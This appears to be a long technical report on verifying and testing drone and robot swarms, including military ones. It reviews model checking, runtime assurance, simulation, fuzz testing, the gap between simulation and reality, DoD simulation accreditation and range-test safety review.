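Almost any swarm can fail if it loses enough messages, so checking only whether it can fail is often of limited use. Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step and computes how likely a property is to hold. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the PRISM model checker to analyse robots that search for food, grab it, carry it to a nest and rest. Searching uses energy and food supplies it. By counting the robots in each state, they could analyse swarms of 100 to 500. They write that they could not have analysed even tens of robots by modelling each one separately.

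One of their formulas, with their numbers filled in, is

P=? [ (t < 2,000 or E ≥ E₀) U t = 10,000 ].

Here t is the time in seconds, E is the swarm's total energy, E₀ is its energy at the start and U means "until". The formula represents the probability that, from 2,000 seconds until 10,000 seconds, the swarm never has less energy than it started with. PRISM returned 0.59. The calculation covered every swarm size from 100 to 500 and chances of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

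The 0.59 probably reflects mostly how many of the food settings made food easy to find, and is little guide to how often a given swarm has bad luck. Konur and colleagues moved the average number of robots between states at each step, rounded to whole robots. For example, if 20 robots are searching and each has a 0.3 chance of finding food, six move on. In a real swarm, all 20 would find nothing about 0.08 per cent of the time (0.7²⁰), but the averaged model leaves out that possibility. In their simulations, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above about 0.5 and lost it below that.

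For a military swarm, the equivalent mistake would be to average over light and heavy jamming and report one probability of success. An official who has to accept the risk needs the probability for the jamming the swarm will face. The official also needs to see the unlucky runs, because those are likely to cause harm. An exact probabilistic model of each vehicle would preserve those runs but bring back the state explosion. Konur and colleagues also left out collision avoidance, so their results do not cover robots getting in each other's way.

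### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A military may want to launch 20 drones one day and 60 the next, and some will drop out on the way. Checking each possible number would take a long time and could never cover all of them. Parameterised verification is meant to give a single proof that a property holds for any number of drones.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for a cutoff, a number c such that if a property holds for c robots, it also holds for every larger group. In their example, each robot moves along its own straight track and halts when its position sensor, which can be off by one, reads three or more. They wanted to prove that whenever a robot halts, it can be certain that every other robot is in the goal region, between positions two and four.

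The property mentions two robots, the one that halts and one other. For this class of system, the cutoff equals the number of robots mentioned, so here it is two. The tool checked a group of two in under a tenth of a second, and the result holds for a group of any size. An ordinary check of 90 robots had not finished building its model after an hour.

The proof works because any extra robot can copy the first one's moves, so it never puts the original two in a situation they could not have faced alone. This assumes that all the robots are identical, that at each step either one robot acts alone or all of them act together, and that robots on separate tracks can't obstruct one another. In a real swarm, an extra drone takes up airspace and radio time, so a proof for two drones on a quiet channel would not carry over to 200 on a crowded one.

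No such tool can give a correct answer for every possible swarm, because the general problem is undecidable. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) studies simple robots that move around a ring of any size. It shows that a program can decide whether the robots always avoid a bad arrangement if they move in synchronised rounds, but that no program can decide whether they eventually reach a desired one under any of the paper's timing assumptions. This suggests that engineers have a better chance of proving that a swarm never leaves its area than that it eventually covers every target.

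Some of this work uses military examples. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a robot swarm of unknown size attacking a position that a robot cannon defends. The method checks whether any number of attackers could reach a forbidden state, such as two robots being in a restricted area.

Robots built to be identical can behave differently once some of them develop faults. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) added faults to a probabilistic model of foraging robots. In the test case, a robot carrying food could drop it whenever it moved. Lomuscio and Pirovano calculated the greatest possible probability that a swarm of any size would deliver at least two items within a given number of steps. The probability fell as drops became more common, but even a faulty swarm could succeed with high probability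 if it had enough time. The model had two million states and took about 400 seconds to build.

The model does not fix the order of some events, and "greatest possible" means that the result assumes the most favourable order. A risk assessor would want the result for the least favourable order, which the logic can also express. The procedure may run forever without giving an answer, though it did finish on this example.

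### Monterey Phoenix

Most of these methods require the engineer to know which property to check. Monterey Phoenix, a modelling tool that researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have applied to drone swarms, is useful earlier, when designers are still working out what could go wrong. The engineer describes what each participant can do and separately lists the constraints on how they interact. The tool then generates every possible sequence of events (an event trace) within a given scope, which limits how often repeated parts of the model can occur. People inspect the traces or write assertions that the tool checks.

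Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, a master's thesis from the school, used it on a swarm searching for people in distress. He modelled seven failures:

- autopilot failure
- low fuel
- a control-surface malfunction
- loss of the link to the ground station
- loss of GPS
- loss of the link to the payload
- crossing the mission's boundary

For each one he also modelled a failsafe, the action that the drone should take in response.

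Comparing the failures was probably the most useful part. Revill had planned for a drone that lost GPS to reduce throttle and try to land, and for one that lost its payload link to try to reconnect. When he looked at the two models together, he saw that a drone without GPS could also try to reconnect first. He reports that such inconsistencies began to appear only after he modelled all the failures and started to rank them. A behaviour in the low-fuel traces surprised him and led him to a new failsafe, which he thinks designers might otherwise have missed until live testing.

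The traces are exhaustive only within the scope, which has to be small. If each drone either works normally or suffers one of the seven failures, two drones have 8² = 64 combinations and ten drones have about a billion, without counting the different orders in which events can occur. Users of such tools assume that most design errors appear in small examples. That seems reasonable for a missing failsafe, but it is doubtful for radio congestion, which may begin only with the fortieth drone. Revill also lists communication between the drones as a topic for further study, although many faults peculiar to swarms arise there.

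### Whether the model fits the world

A successful check proves that the model has the property, but it provides no evidence that the model describes the swarm. For example, if the model assumes that messages never get lost, a proof that B always learns of A's bids would be useless under jamming.

Whether a swarm passes verification can depend on the model's assumptions about when the robots move. Dixon and colleagues tried four. When all robots moved at once, groups of two passed. Under the other three assumptions, in which robots take turns or one may move many times before another does, even groups of two failed. The researchers judged these failures to be artefacts, because the real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. That seems right for their robots. But in the outdoor drone flights described earlier, one message took 2.8 seconds to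 arrive, and a drone that reacts nearly three seconds late behaves much like a robot waiting for its turn. A military swarm might well need one of the assumptions they rejected.

Antuña and colleagues had a similar experience when they wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with explicit collision avoidance, and some verdicts changed. Two robots taking strict turns on a five-by-five grid had failed in the earlier model but passed in the new one. They believe their version is closer to how the algorithm was meant to work, but they say someone still has to investigate whether either model is wrong. They also found that three robots passed on a four-by-four grid but failed on a five-by-five one. On a very small grid with wrapped edges, a lost robot soon meets the others from the far side, which would not happen in a field.

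A grid leaves out continuous motion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes models that include it, in which analysis software calculates every position the robots could reach over time. The researchers found many ways to build the model, even for a simple system. Versions that were equivalent in theory differed greatly in how far the analysis could scale, so engineers may be tempted to choose a model because their computer can finish analyzing it.

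Verification also needs a model of the robot's environment. Many proofs about robots leave this out, as Lyons, Arkin and colleagues point out in *Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments*, a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Such a proof might show that a robot never commands a speed that would cause a collision without showing that nobody will push it into an obstacle, or that a bomb-disposal robot has cut the right wire without showing that the bomb has failed to explode.

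Lyons and colleagues also warn against rewriting software by hand in a verification language, because the new version may not match the code that runs on the robot. Their tool translates the mission program automatically and combines it with ready-made models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. A designer can then check, for example, whether the robot will, with a chosen probability, pass within 0.1 metres of every waypoint and finish in under 100 seconds. They report that the tool's predictions agreed with trials of real robots. Such agreement is much stronger evidence than a proof alone, though it covers only the missions and environments they tried.

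Counterexamples are usually easier to test outside the model than proofs are, because an engineer can replay them. Dixon and colleagues set up a separate simulation with the starting positions from their three-robot failures and saw the same kinds of failure. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, went further and combined model checking with simulations and real robots. If a replay doesn't reproduce the fault, the engineer learns something about the model. A proof can't be replayed in this way, so the engineer has to examine its assumptions one by one.

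### Runtime assurance on one vehicle

Runtime assurance needs a much smaller proof because engineers verify only a simple system that can overrule the complex software. This system has a monitor that measures how close the vehicle is to a limit, a switching condition that determines when to intervene, and a fallback action that keeps the vehicle safe.

Suppose a small drone may not cross a boundary. It flies straight towards the boundary at v = 20 metres a second, can brake at a = 4 metres per second squared and takes τ = 0.5 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is

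vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

If the drone's position estimate may be wrong by up to five metres, the monitor has to intervene when the boundary appears to be 65 metres away. It then switches to the fallback, which is to brake and hover. Even if a neural network were steering the drone and commanded full speed ahead, the drone would still stop in time.

The engineer has to prove only that the monitor calculates the distance correctly and that braking works from every speed the drone can reach, which is far easier than proving anything about the network. This arrangement also fits the safety standard's definition of semi-autonomous software. Test ranges use their own monitors to stop vehicles that stray.

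The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the world. A strong tailwind might lengthen the stopping distance, and GPS jamming might produce a position error of 50 metres instead of five. If the monitor uses the same GPS receiver as the main software, one fault can give both the wrong position. A separate sensor reduces this risk but adds weight and expense.

The fallback also has to suit the vehicle. A quadrotor can hover, but a glide bomb can't stop in the air, so its fallback must be something like steering to an impact point planners chose in advance. The failsafe location in Golden Horde's first flight was such a point, although no safety monitor sent the bombs there. Planners need to know that the chosen point will be free of people whenever the fallback operates. Late in a bomb's dive, there may be no time for any fallback.

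### Runtime assurance in a swarm

In a swarm, a vehicle's safe response can endanger its neighbours. Suppose two drones fly in line at 20 metres a second, 30 metres apart, and the leader's monitor makes it brake. If both can brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by 20 metres for every second the follower takes to react. A follower that relies on radio messages sent twice a second may wait half a second for the next one, which leaves a gap of 20 metres. If it misses two messages in a row, it may wait 1.5 seconds, which closes the gap completely. If 40 per cent of messages were lost, as in the outdoor flights, and the losses were independent, this would happen 16 per cent of the time.

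The leader's monitor and fallback both worked correctly in this example, and someone who verified the leader alone would have approved them. To verify the leader and follower together, an engineer must also account for the spacing between them, the follower's brakes and the radio.

Phillips and colleagues flew drones with collision checks, a form of runtime assurance designed for groups, in which drones brake when their boxes of reachable positions overlap. These checks need space between drones. At ten metres a second, a drone can travel 40 metres in four seconds, so in a dense swarm many boxes would overlap and the drones would brake often. A drone that has received no recent box from a neighbour also cannot run the check against that neighbour.

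Frequent braking can stall the group. If four drones approach the same crossing point from four sides, each may detect a conflict, brake and wait for the others to clear the point. None of them moves again, and the search ends even though no drone has broken a safety rule. The Navy's idling drone boats had a related problem. Designers can add priorities, such as letting the lowest-numbered drone go first, or random waiting times, but they then have to verify these rules too, including what happens when the drone with priority has crashed.

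One fallback can also trigger others. Suppose drone 5 relays messages between the ground station and five drones beyond a hill, and every drone returns home if it loses its link. When drone 5 runs low on fuel and leaves, the other five lose contact and turn back too. A single fuel warning has removed six drones from the mission, and five of them may be flying home along the same route at the same height.

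Model checking is useful here because the switching logic is much smaller than the rest of the software. If each of ten drones is either operating normally or in its fallback, the group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a checker can search them all. Counting only how many drones are in fallback reduces these to 11, but it would hide the relay problem, which depends on which drone has left. The engineer would have to track drone 5 separately and count only the others. Adding positions and speeds makes the model grow quickly again.

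Some group failures have no obvious monitor. When A and B both take task 1, neither is near a boundary or another drone, and each registers the tasks as covered. A monitor on either drone would detect nothing wrong unless it received the other's choice, and the message loss that caused the failure might also block that information. A central monitor on the ground would have the same problem when the radio failed.

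Designers must also decide how readily the monitors should intervene. If each drone's monitor has a 1 per cent chance of intervening unnecessarily during a mission, a swarm of 50 has about a 39 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary intervention, assuming the errors are independent. If the monitors waited longer before intervening, there would be fewer false alarms, but the drones would have less room to stop. An enemy can also cause false alarms on purpose. If the swarm goes home whenever it loses its link, a jammer could end the mission without damaging any drones. Letting the drones continue without a link would prevent this, but armed drones would then carry on with the mission when nobody could call them back.

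## What simulation can show about a swarm

A simulation runs a swarm's mission in a virtual world and records what happens. It follows one run at a time, so, unlike a model checker, it can't prove that a failure never occurs. But it can include momentum, wind, radio delays and the real swarm software, which together would give a model checker far too many states to search.

### From abstract models to real aircraft

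In the simplest simulations, each drone is a dot on a map that moves at a fixed speed, and each message arrives with a set probability. These abstract models run quickly and expose faults in the coordination rules. For example, a few runs with lost messages would show drones A and B both choosing task 1. But the models can't expose faults that depend on how a vehicle moves. A dot can turn on the spot, so two dots may avoid each other in a space where real drones, which need room to turn, would collide.

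Physics simulators calculate the forces on each vehicle and update its motion many times a second, so they can expose overshoots and collisions that abstract models miss. However, researchers often write a separate version of the swarm algorithm for the simulator, so coding errors in the operational version won't appear. Physics simulators also leave out some physics. For example, a drone may drop suddenly when it flies through the wash of another drone's propellers, but this will happen in the simulation only if someone has modelled the wash.

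Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the real code, which can contain many errors that a simplified version lacks. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports 105 confirmed logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots for single drones. One flaw in PX4 can cause a drone to keep flying to its next waypoint after it is ordered to pause. Some commands also skip the check that should keep the drone out of restricted airspace. A swarm simulator that assumed drones pause when told to would never reveal the first flaw, which could cause collisions in a swarm that relied on pausing to avoid them. The remaining weakness of software-in-the-loop simulation is timing, because the code runs on an ordinary computer that may be much faster than the one in the vehicle.

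Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs the code on the vehicle's own electronics and feeds them simulated sensor readings. If the software must process messages from neighbouring munitions every 100 milliseconds, a desktop computer might take 20 milliseconds while the computer in a small munition takes 150. Messages would then pile up, and the munition would act on increasingly old information. Only a test on the real electronics would expose this problem. Such a test can also expose faults in the connections between components, such as the one that spoiled Golden Horde's first flight, but only if testers use the same software load the bomb will carry.

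The electronics have to run in real time, so 10,000 missions of ten minutes each would take 69 days on one set of equipment. Few programmes can afford fifty sets, so testers usually have to simulate most of the swarm. The antennas, the vibration and the camera's view are also simulated.

In the most realistic simulations, a few live vehicles fly alongside simulated ones. For example, four real drones might share a mission with 46 simulated drones. The four face real wind and use real sensors, and the operator has to manage what looks like a swarm of fifty. But the simulated drones don't transmit from the air, so this test can't show whether fifty radios would overload the channel. The link between the test range and the computer also adds a delay, which testers might mistake for a fault in the swarm. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends both extensive simulation and these mixed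 tests for autonomous systems.

### Random sampling and statistical model checking

The most common way to use a simulator is random sampling, or the Monte Carlo method. The computer draws the starting positions, wind and faults at random, runs the mission, and repeats this many times. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026) used this method on groups of two, four and eight simulated quadcopters searching a grid of 64 squares for a randomly placed target. Each configuration ran 100 times. In other runs, some of the eight drones failed at random, and the simulator recorded how long the rest took to reassign their tasks.

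That many runs is enough to compare average search times but can easily miss a rare failure. The results also depend on the distributions that the computer draws from. If engineers include only light winds and short radio dropouts, more runs won't show how the swarm performs in strong winds or long dropouts.

Statistical model checking combines random sampling with the formulas from model checking. The earlier requirement, for example, was that tasks 1 and 2 each have exactly one drone from ten seconds into the search until it ends, with a probability of at least 0.99. The simulator runs the search, dropping messages at random, and a program checks the log against the formula and marks the run as a pass or a failure. After enough runs, a statistical test determines whether the pass rate supports a probability of at least 0.99.

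Engineers can fix the number of runs in advance and report an estimate with a margin of error. They can also use a sequential test, in which they check after every run whether the results fit better with, say, a true rate of 0.995 or 0.985, and stop when the results clearly favor one. The test needs few runs for a very good or very bad swarm and many more for one close to the threshold.

In statistical model checking, the number of simulation runs depends on the precision engineers want, not on how many states the swarm has. A swarm of fifty drones therefore needs no more runs than a pair for the same margin of error, although each run takes longer. The method also keeps unlucky runs, which the averaged model used by Konur and colleagues left out.

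A verdict based on simulation runs has a known chance of being wrong, and no number of passing runs can prove that a failure is impossible. Each run also has to end, so engineers can check a property such as "the swarm eventually covers every target" only by setting a time limit. A bigger difficulty for military swarms is that every uncertain event needs a probability. Engineers can measure how often a radio drops a message on a quiet range, but an enemy chooses when to jam it, and that choice has no obvious probability.

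### Automated search for failures

When the worst case matters more than the average, engineers can use a program to search for it. In fuzz testing, a program generates inputs, checks for failures and usually uses the results to choose the next inputs. Wei, Timmis and Alexander developed an early search-based method for testing swarms, partly because they had found little published work on the subject.

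Fuzzing tools for ordinary software usually favour inputs that run new lines of code. In *SwarmFlawFinder*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues argue that this doesn't work well for swarms, because drones repeat the same loop throughout a mission and a few tests cover most of it. Their tool adds an intruder drone that gets in the swarm's way without hitting it. It then estimates how much the intruder and other objects influenced each member of the swarm, and looks for tests that produce new patterns of influence. A mission fails if a member of the swarm crashes into something other than the intruder, or the mission takes more than about twice its usual time.

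Jung and colleagues ran the tool for 24 hours on each of four navigation, search and rescue algorithms, with four to fifteen drones. It found 42 flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed. One algorithm, which assigned tasks by bidding, waited forever for a crashed drone to finish its task. The only navigation algorithm steered a drone that was far from the group back towards it so strongly that the drone flew into a wall. In a third algorithm, drones chose a route round an obstacle without checking that the route was clear.

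In the navigation algorithm, each repair fixed the flaw it was meant for, but two repairs conflicted. One made the drones wait for stragglers and the other made them avoid obstacles more actively, so together they often left the swarm stuck. With every repair in place, 104 test runs still failed, compared with 1,554 before. After the researchers adjusted two settings, another 24-hour search found no failures. This is good evidence for repeating the whole search after each change to a swarm's software, since testing only the repaired part would have missed the conflict.

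The scenario also limits what a search can find. When the researchers removed one moving obstacle from the navigation algorithm's mission, four of its 20 flaws no longer appeared. The four algorithms are a convenience sample. The researchers found 46 with available code, of which 26 would run, and only four of those had cooperating drones and allowed outside objects. All four are research programs, one only 752 lines long, so the total of 42 flaws is weak evidence of how many to expect in military software, though the kinds of flaw are probably more general.

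*RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead guides the search with five requirements written in temporal logic, covering distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing and progress towards the goal. The tool scores the margin by which the swarm meets or misses each requirement. If drones must stay at least two metres from obstacles, a drone at 2.3 metres scores +0.3 and one at 1.8 metres scores −0.2. The tool adjusts and combines these scores across the swarm, then places the intruder where the total falls most.

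They tested three algorithms, two of which Jung and colleagues had also used. For four drones running the navigation algorithm, a random search produced 278 failures in 2,000 missions, SwarmFlawFinder 1,521 and the simpler version of the new tool 1,803. The last figure is a failure rate of about 90 per cent, but it measures how well the tool finds failures, not how often the swarm would fail in use. Without an intruder, the same swarm failed in only one of 50 missions, or 2 per cent.

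The better search still missed three flaws that SwarmFlawFinder had found in the navigation algorithm, all of which made the swarm stall or run late. The new tool's score weighted obstacles heavily, so the drones crashed before they could run out of time. Another algorithm didn't count collisions between its own drones as failures and had no way to avoid them. Zhou and colleagues left spacing out of the score for that algorithm, so a swarm could pass the test even if its drones flew through one another. The researchers reproduced some of the navigation algorithm's failures with small real drones, including a mid-air collision, so at least those were not quirks of the simulator.

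Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, extended SwarmFuzz, an earlier tool that searches for cases in which a small error in one drone's position makes a different drone crash. They ran 100 simulated missions in each of six set-ups, with groups of five, ten and fifteen drones. For one algorithm, which other researchers had already flown on 30 real drones, the tool found such a case in 48.8 per cent of missions on average. The rate rose with group size, from 21 to 54 per cent for the smaller of two position errors. No mission had a collision without the error.

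The tool found no failures in a second algorithm, and when it finds none it reports that the mission is resilient. Yao and colleagues suspected that the search was at fault and redesigned it. The new version found failures in an average of 60.2 and 86.5 per cent of missions for the two algorithms. Anyone who had relied on the first tool would have approved an algorithm that failed in most missions. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the search works, for example that it finds faults engineers have planted on purpose.

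### The Bristol cloakroom study

None of these studies measured how far a simulated swarm's behaviour differs from a real one's, which engineers call the reality gap. Abeywickrama and colleagues provide some figures, because they ran the same task in two simulators and with physical robots at the University of Bristol. Five robots searched a room 3.7 metres square for three carriers, the platforms that hold people's jackets, and took them to a deposit area along one wall. One corner had a fire exit, and the safety rule barred robots from a zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of it. Only one robot at a time could be in a buffer strip around the zone.

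In the low-fidelity simulator, carriers were simple circles, robots recognised every object perfectly and each carrier disappeared once a robot had delivered it. The high-fidelity simulator modelled gravity, friction and collisions, added noise and left delivered carriers on the floor. It also ran the same code as the physical robots. The researchers ran the low-fidelity simulator 1,000 times and the high-fidelity one ten times, then held five physical trials. Each run and trial lasted 200 seconds, which makes about 56 hours of simulated activity at low fidelity, 33 minutes at high fidelity and 17 minutes with the physical robots.

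The robots broke the fire-exit rule at all three levels. The researchers also built models from the simulation data and checked them exhaustively with PRISM. In the model based on the low-fidelity runs, PRISM found a path on which a robot was in the forbidden zone by the eleventh time step. The low-fidelity data alone was enough to reveal a second problem. Robots were avoiding things more often than they were searching, carrying or delivering, which could leave them dodging one another without getting any work done.

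The amount of rule-breaking differed considerably between the better simulator and the real room.

| Average time per 200-second trial | High-fidelity simulation (10 runs) | Physical robots (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

Two or more robots were in the buffer together for four times as long in reality as in simulation, the largest relative difference of any measure. This measure also depends most directly on robots interacting. It would be worrying if simulators were generally less accurate about crowding than about individual movement, but one study of five robots can't establish that.

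Five trials are enough to show that the swarm can break the rule. The rule forbids any entry at any time, so one clear entry violates it, and the real robots spent over a third of the average trial in the zone. The agreement between all three levels gives the developers good reason to pay for a redesign. The researchers suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon that the robots would avoid.

But five trials are too few to determine how large the reality gap is. The robots wander at random, so results vary from one trial to the next. The five trials averaged 73 seconds, or 365 seconds in total. If a robot had happened to sit in the zone for one entire trial, the other four would have averaged 41 seconds, less than the simulator's 46. The researchers expect that averaging over many more trials might narrow the difference, but say that physical trials cost too much to find out.

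The overhead cameras also lost sight of the robots at times, for instance when they were underneath a carrier, and recorded positions for only 79 to 90 per cent of each trial. The longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. The researchers used the nearest available reading for each second, so a robot's entry to or exit from the zone during a gap could be mistimed or missing in the record. Five trials would not prove that a redesign had worked either, because 17 minutes without an entry would be weak evidence about a cloakroom that is open all evening.

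### Accrediting a simulation for a stated use

A simulator that is good enough for one question may be misleading for another. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024) reflects this in its definitions, which apply to the simulation itself. Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use, and accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for that use.

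The process starts with a detailed statement of the simulation's intended use, including the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation and what kind of output they need. For a swarm, the use might be to estimate from random runs how often twelve munitions leave a target uncovered when up to 30 per cent of messages are lost. The users set criteria that the simulation has to meet. Engineers then verify and validate it, and record the results, assumptions, limitations and risks. The accreditation authority, which can be a person or an organisation, makes and records a decision. The documents have to identify the exact version of the simulation and its data. Verification and validation continue throughout the simulation's life.

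The cloakroom case shows why the stated use matters. The high-fidelity simulator agreed with the real robots on whether they can block the fire exit, so it would be a reasonable choice for answering that question, but a poor one for estimating how long they block it unless an error of 27 seconds in 73 is acceptable.

The instruction sets no maximum acceptable error. It calls for effort in proportion to the importance and risk of using the results, and leaves the criteria to be set case by case. It describes methods for quantifying a simulation's uncertainty, but as a supplement to the required evidence. Two programmes could therefore both follow the instruction and accredit similar swarm simulators with very different errors. Some flexibility is sensible, since a simulator for comparing early designs needs less accuracy than one that supports a decision to field a weapon. But an official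 can learn very little from a simulator's accreditation without also reading the criteria.

The Department of Defense has a separate manual for simulations that support operational and live-fire tests, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). It replaced memoranda from as far back as 2002.

### Radio links, jamming and enemy tactics

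Engineers validate a simulation by comparing it with an established body of knowledge about the thing it simulates, which Instruction 5000.61 calls a referent. They can get a referent for a drone's flight by flying the drone and recording its path. Referents are harder to get for the parts of a swarm simulation that matter most in combat.

Radio links vary with the terrain, the direction each antenna points and the number of vehicles transmitting. A simulator based on specifications would presumably have given the eight identical drones in the outdoor flights the same message delays, and so missed the two that behaved differently. Engineers could put the measured delays into the simulator, but those measurements came from eight drones at one site and may not apply to eighty in a city.

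Testers can rarely obtain an enemy's jamming equipment, but they can measure how a swarm responds to their own jammers and estimate how the enemy's might differ. Researchers often have less to work with. Yao and colleagues had no transmitter, so they changed the position readings inside the simulator. Their results show how a swarm algorithm responds to a wrong position, but not how a real receiver would behave.

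The instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority for validating simulated enemy forces. This is a useful safeguard, because a programme office might otherwise test its swarm against an enemy that is too weak. But the agency can only validate against what it knows, which is mostly what an enemy owns and has done before, and a new kind of swarm gives the enemy a reason to try something else.

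Simulation may be more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Engineers can run the same mission against many plausible jammers and tactics, including some that an automated search has chosen to do the most damage. If the swarm covers its targets in every run, the exact strength of the jammer isn't very important. If it succeeds when 20 per cent of messages are lost but fails at 30 per cent, the engineers know they have to measure message loss on a test range.

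### Colosseum and the cost argument

After the Golden Horde flights, the Air Force moved the programme's work on collaborative weapons into Colosseum, a digital environment for developing and testing them. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tools, surrogate drones for quick flight tests of new algorithms, and exercises that mix live and simulated vehicles. It also wants to open Colosseum to companies that don't normally build weapons. A small software firm, which is unlikely to have its own guided bombs or an F-16, could test a new play in a simulator.

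General Arnold Bunch, who led Air Force Materiel Command, argued in Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* that live tests take a lot of money and labour, so it is more efficient to refine ideas in a virtual environment before testing them in the open air. The Air Force also planned to use virtual experiments to work out how much it would gain from collaborative weapons before committing to buy any.

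The fuzz tests by Zhou and colleagues give an idea of how much simulation saves. Their 2,000 missions with the four-drone navigation algorithm took about 44 hours of computing. All 1,803 failures were crashes, more than any programme would accept with real drones to study one algorithm.

The argument is strong for finding faults and comparing designs, because engineers can confirm a suspected fault with a few flights. It is much weaker for estimating how often a swarm will fail. Engineers can easily add another thousand runs, but if the simulator delivers messages too quickly, it will do so in every one of them. More runs reduce the error from chance but not the error in the simulator. Bunch allowed for this, since he wanted virtual trials to come before live ones, not replace them. The laboratory's fact sheet, however, doesn't compare Colosseum's predictions with flight results, and without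 that comparison outsiders can't judge how much to trust the predictions.

A shared environment also creates the risk that competing designs will fail in the same way at the same time. If every company develops its software in Colosseum, they may all come to depend on the same unrealistic feature, such as radios that recover instantly after jamming. The Air Force could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret from developers and by regularly flying surrogates to test the simulator's predictions.

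## What range tests can show and how a range contains a swarm

If a simulator delivers messages too quickly, engineers can correct it only with measurements from real radios in flight. Range tests supply those measurements, but they also put fast, sometimes armed vehicles in the air under software that nobody fully trusts yet. Testers therefore have to contain the swarm, and most ways of containing it make the test less like combat.

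### What only a flight can supply

When a drone banks, its antenna points in a different direction and its body may block the signal, so two drones can receive each other's signals well on one leg of a search and badly on the next. Glare and vibration affect the cameras, and gusts push neighbouring drones by different amounts. A hot computer and a draining battery can change the software's timing. A person at a real control station may misread the display or send a command ten seconds late, while a simulated operator makes these mistakes only if someone has modelled them.

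Engineers use flight data to correct the simulator. Suppose the simulator delivers every message in 0.05 seconds. The engineers fly five drones, record when each message leaves and arrives, and find that most take 0.08 seconds but one in 200 takes more than a second. They put the measured delays into the simulator, rerun the mission, and compare the result with a second flight, whose data they did not use for the correction. Matching only the first flight would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because engineers can adjust a simulator with enough settings to match almost any data they already have.

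*Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a study from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, took one swarming algorithm through modelling, software-in-the-loop simulation and flight. Over two days, the researchers collected 13 sets of data from swarms of three vehicles. The distances between vehicles differed from the ideal by 5.61 metres on average, and the vehicles broke their separation limits less than 6.39 per cent of the time. In the best cases, the average error was 0.27 metres and the vehicles broke the limits 0.43 per cent of the time.

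The overall average error was about 21 times that of the best run. A team that flew only once and got a good run would have reported that the swarm was accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Repeated flights are worthwhile partly because they reveal this spread, although these flights covered only two days of weather.

The vehicles sent five updates a second and lost 4.94 per cent of their packets on average, about an eighth of the loss rate in the outdoor flights by Phillips and colleagues. Because the rates differed this much between two small outdoor swarms, an engineer who used either one for a third swarm could be badly wrong.

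The study used flights to verify the algorithm against its ideal spacing. It also validated a framework for testing the algorithm, but this does not establish that the swarm would do a useful job for a military user. The researchers describe their combined analysis as giving a complete understanding of vehicle behaviour, which seems too strong for three vehicles and 13 sets of data. Their description of the work as a baseline for later studies fits the evidence better.

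### From the test plan to the first flight

A range test starts with a written plan. Under the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Research Test Review, Approval, and Oversight* (2025), a plan typically lists the objectives, procedures, data to collect, safety limits, emergency procedures, and the results the team expects from analysis or simulation. Recording the expected results before the flight makes it a test of the simulator as well as the swarm, because nobody can adjust the prediction afterwards.

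The plan normally has separate criteria for completion and success. For a swarm that has to cope with losses, the completion criterion might be ten flights with usable records from every vehicle. The success criterion might be that the survivors take over a lost vehicle's task within ten seconds in at least nine of those flights. If they do so in only six, the test is complete but the swarm has failed.

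The plan then goes through two reviews. In the technical review, experts from outside the programme judge whether the method can answer the question and whether the team has enough time, equipment and instruments. In the safety review, reviewers look for ways the test could injure people or damage property and for ways to reduce the danger. A plan can pass one review and fail the other. For example, flying every drone on a short tether would be very safe but would show almost nothing about how a swarm searches a valley.

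Under the Air Force Test Center's test safety policy (2022), the test team identifies hazards and proposes precautions and an overall risk level. Independent reviewers can change that level before an official accepts the remaining risk. The amount of review varies. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists a formal board, an electronic review and a separate procedure for tests with negligible risk.

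These approvals cover only the risk of running the test. An official who approves a flight over empty desert has not accepted the risk of using the same swarm near a town. Reviewers may also miss hazards, and the Air Force Test Center tells staff not to assume that a test is safe because someone has approved it. That advice is especially important for a swarm, because reviewers can't list every behaviour that its vehicles might produce together.

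Just before flying, the team may hold a readiness review to go over the hazards, emergency procedures and go/no-go criteria. For a swarm of twelve, sensible criteria would include the same software version on every drone, a response from all twelve emergency receivers and wind below a set speed. If one drone has an old version, the team should either stop or record that it is testing a mixed swarm.

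### Building up from few vehicles to many

Testers rarely start with the whole swarm. They might fly one vehicle with simulated teammates, then two at different heights, then four, and increase the number only if each stage goes as expected. A group of n vehicles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that can collide or disagree:

| Vehicles | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 50 | 1,225 |

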